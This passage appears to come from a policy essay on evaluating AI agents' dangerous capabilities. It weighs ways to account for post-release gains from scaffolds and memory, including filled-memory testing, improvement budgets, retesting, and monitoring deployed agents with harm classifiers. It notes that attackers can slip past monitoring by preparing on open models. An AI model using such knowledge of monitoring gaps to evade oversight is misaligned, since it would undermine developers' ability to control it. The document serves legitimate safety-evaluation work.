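An assessor can rely less on a borrowed estimate by measuring more of the gain before recording the score, or by watching for gains after release.

| Alternative | Cost | Main weakness | Value once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with memory already filled | Days of practice runs, mostly one after another | An attacker's notes may be better | Some, since it raises the score before release |
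| A set budget for improving the agent | Under $36 for Wei and colleagues, about $22,000 for the DGM | Covers only what the testers try | Some, for attackers with a similar budget |
| Testing again when the scaffold changes | Up to a full assessment for each major change | Misses private scaffolds | Reveals the danger, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Monitoring deployed agents | Continuous checks on customers' use | Misses preparation on other models | None |
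| Limiting stored memory | A less useful product | Customers can keep their own notes | None |

To test an agent with filled memory, the assessor lets it practise on similar tasks and keep its notes for the real test. The score then includes the gain from memory, so the allowance has to cover only what an attacker's notes would add beyond the assessor's. If the practice tasks are too close to the test, the agent memorises answers and the score is too high. If they are too different, its notes are useless and the assessor may wrongly conclude that memory adds nothing.

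With a set improvement budget, the assessor gives a team, or the agent itself, a fixed amount of money and time to improve the agent before the final score. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. They also suggest assessing targets that attackers can retry separately from those they cannot.

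A small budget can stop short of this point. According to Wei and colleagues, success over repeated tries often follows the curve exp(a·k^(−b)), where k is the number of tries and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Fitting this curve to their scores of 58 per cent after one try and 81 per cent after ten gives an estimate of about 88 per cent after 33 tries, the most that their eight GPU-hours allowed. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but the estimate suggests that the score was still rising after ten tries.

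Their ban on outside help also excluded web browsing, stronger models and human experts, all of which a real attacker could use. For tests of a model's safeguards, Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the testers advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Capability testers could get a similar head start from a collection of the best public scaffolds and skills.

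A rule can specify a budget more easily than a forecast. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered versions of a model that someone else had fine-tuned with less than a stated amount of compute. A rule for frozen models could similarly state how much money and time testers must spend on the scaffold.

Repeating the full assessment whenever the scaffold changes could be expensive, because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect tracking the scaffold to produce false alarms. A short test could filter these out. The developer in the example could run the model with each new public scaffold on a fixed set of tasks, and order a full assessment once the gain reaches half the allowance. The allowance is 1.39 in log-odds, and half of that doubles the odds of success, so the trigger would be a rise in the score from 20 to 33 per cent. A set of 100 tasks is barely large enough to distinguish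 those two scores.

Rankings are a poor substitute for the check because they don't show how close a model is to the threshold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made score predictions less accurate but left the order of the agents stable. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which model to test first.

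Through monitoring, the developer looks for dangerous use instead of predicting it. Shah and colleagues describe classifiers that estimate the probability of harm from a model's outputs, checks on its internal activity, and manual audits, after which the developer can restrict a user's access. Monitoring can catch a gain that no assessor expected. A developer that hosts the model can also see any notes that the customer's software puts into a prompt, which show part of what the agent has learned, but it can't see the rest of the store. The warning may come too late if attackers prepare their scaffold on an open model first.

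A provider could limit memory by capping or regularly erasing the notes its agents keep. This works poorly against customers, because anyone can save text on their own computer and paste it into the next prompt. It is more useful when a company runs its own agents on AI research and controls the whole scaffold. Even there, the limit makes agents perform worse, since ARC Prize's tests show that a model can do much worse when its harness drops what it learned earlier in a task.

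For a hosted model, it makes sense to put most of the effort into testing with filled memory and an improvement budget, then use monitoring and the repeated tests that Redwood Research recommends for the remaining gains. For a model with public weights, the developer has to measure as much of the gains as it can before release and use the margin to cover the rest.

### The objection that every model would fail

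Developers could object that a cautious allowance fails every useful model. Under the Palisade row in the table, a model passes only if it scores 7 per cent or less on the test, and GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of the same kind of challenge on one try in a plain scaffold. If weak and strong models both fail, a developer can't use the rule to decide which of them needs safeguards. The rule also requires safeguards for every release, which gives the developer a reason to raise the threshold quietly until its models pass.

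This is a good argument against using the largest published gain for every model. It is a weaker argument against a large allowance for a model that has had little testing, because the developer can reduce the allowance by testing the model further. Suppose the developer gives the example model well-written hacking skills and its score rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The score now includes the gain from skills. If METR's 0.36 is a fair estimate of what a better scaffold would still add, the model would end at about 44 per cent and pass. With its original score of 20 per cent and the borrowed gain of 1.39, it would have had no margin.

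Some models will still fail after this work, and the developer will then have evidence from its own tests that they are close to the threshold. The objection is strongest for models with public weights, because the allowance has to cover years of other people's improvements and few capable models could pass. A smaller allowance would let more of them pass, but the later improvements would be no less likely.
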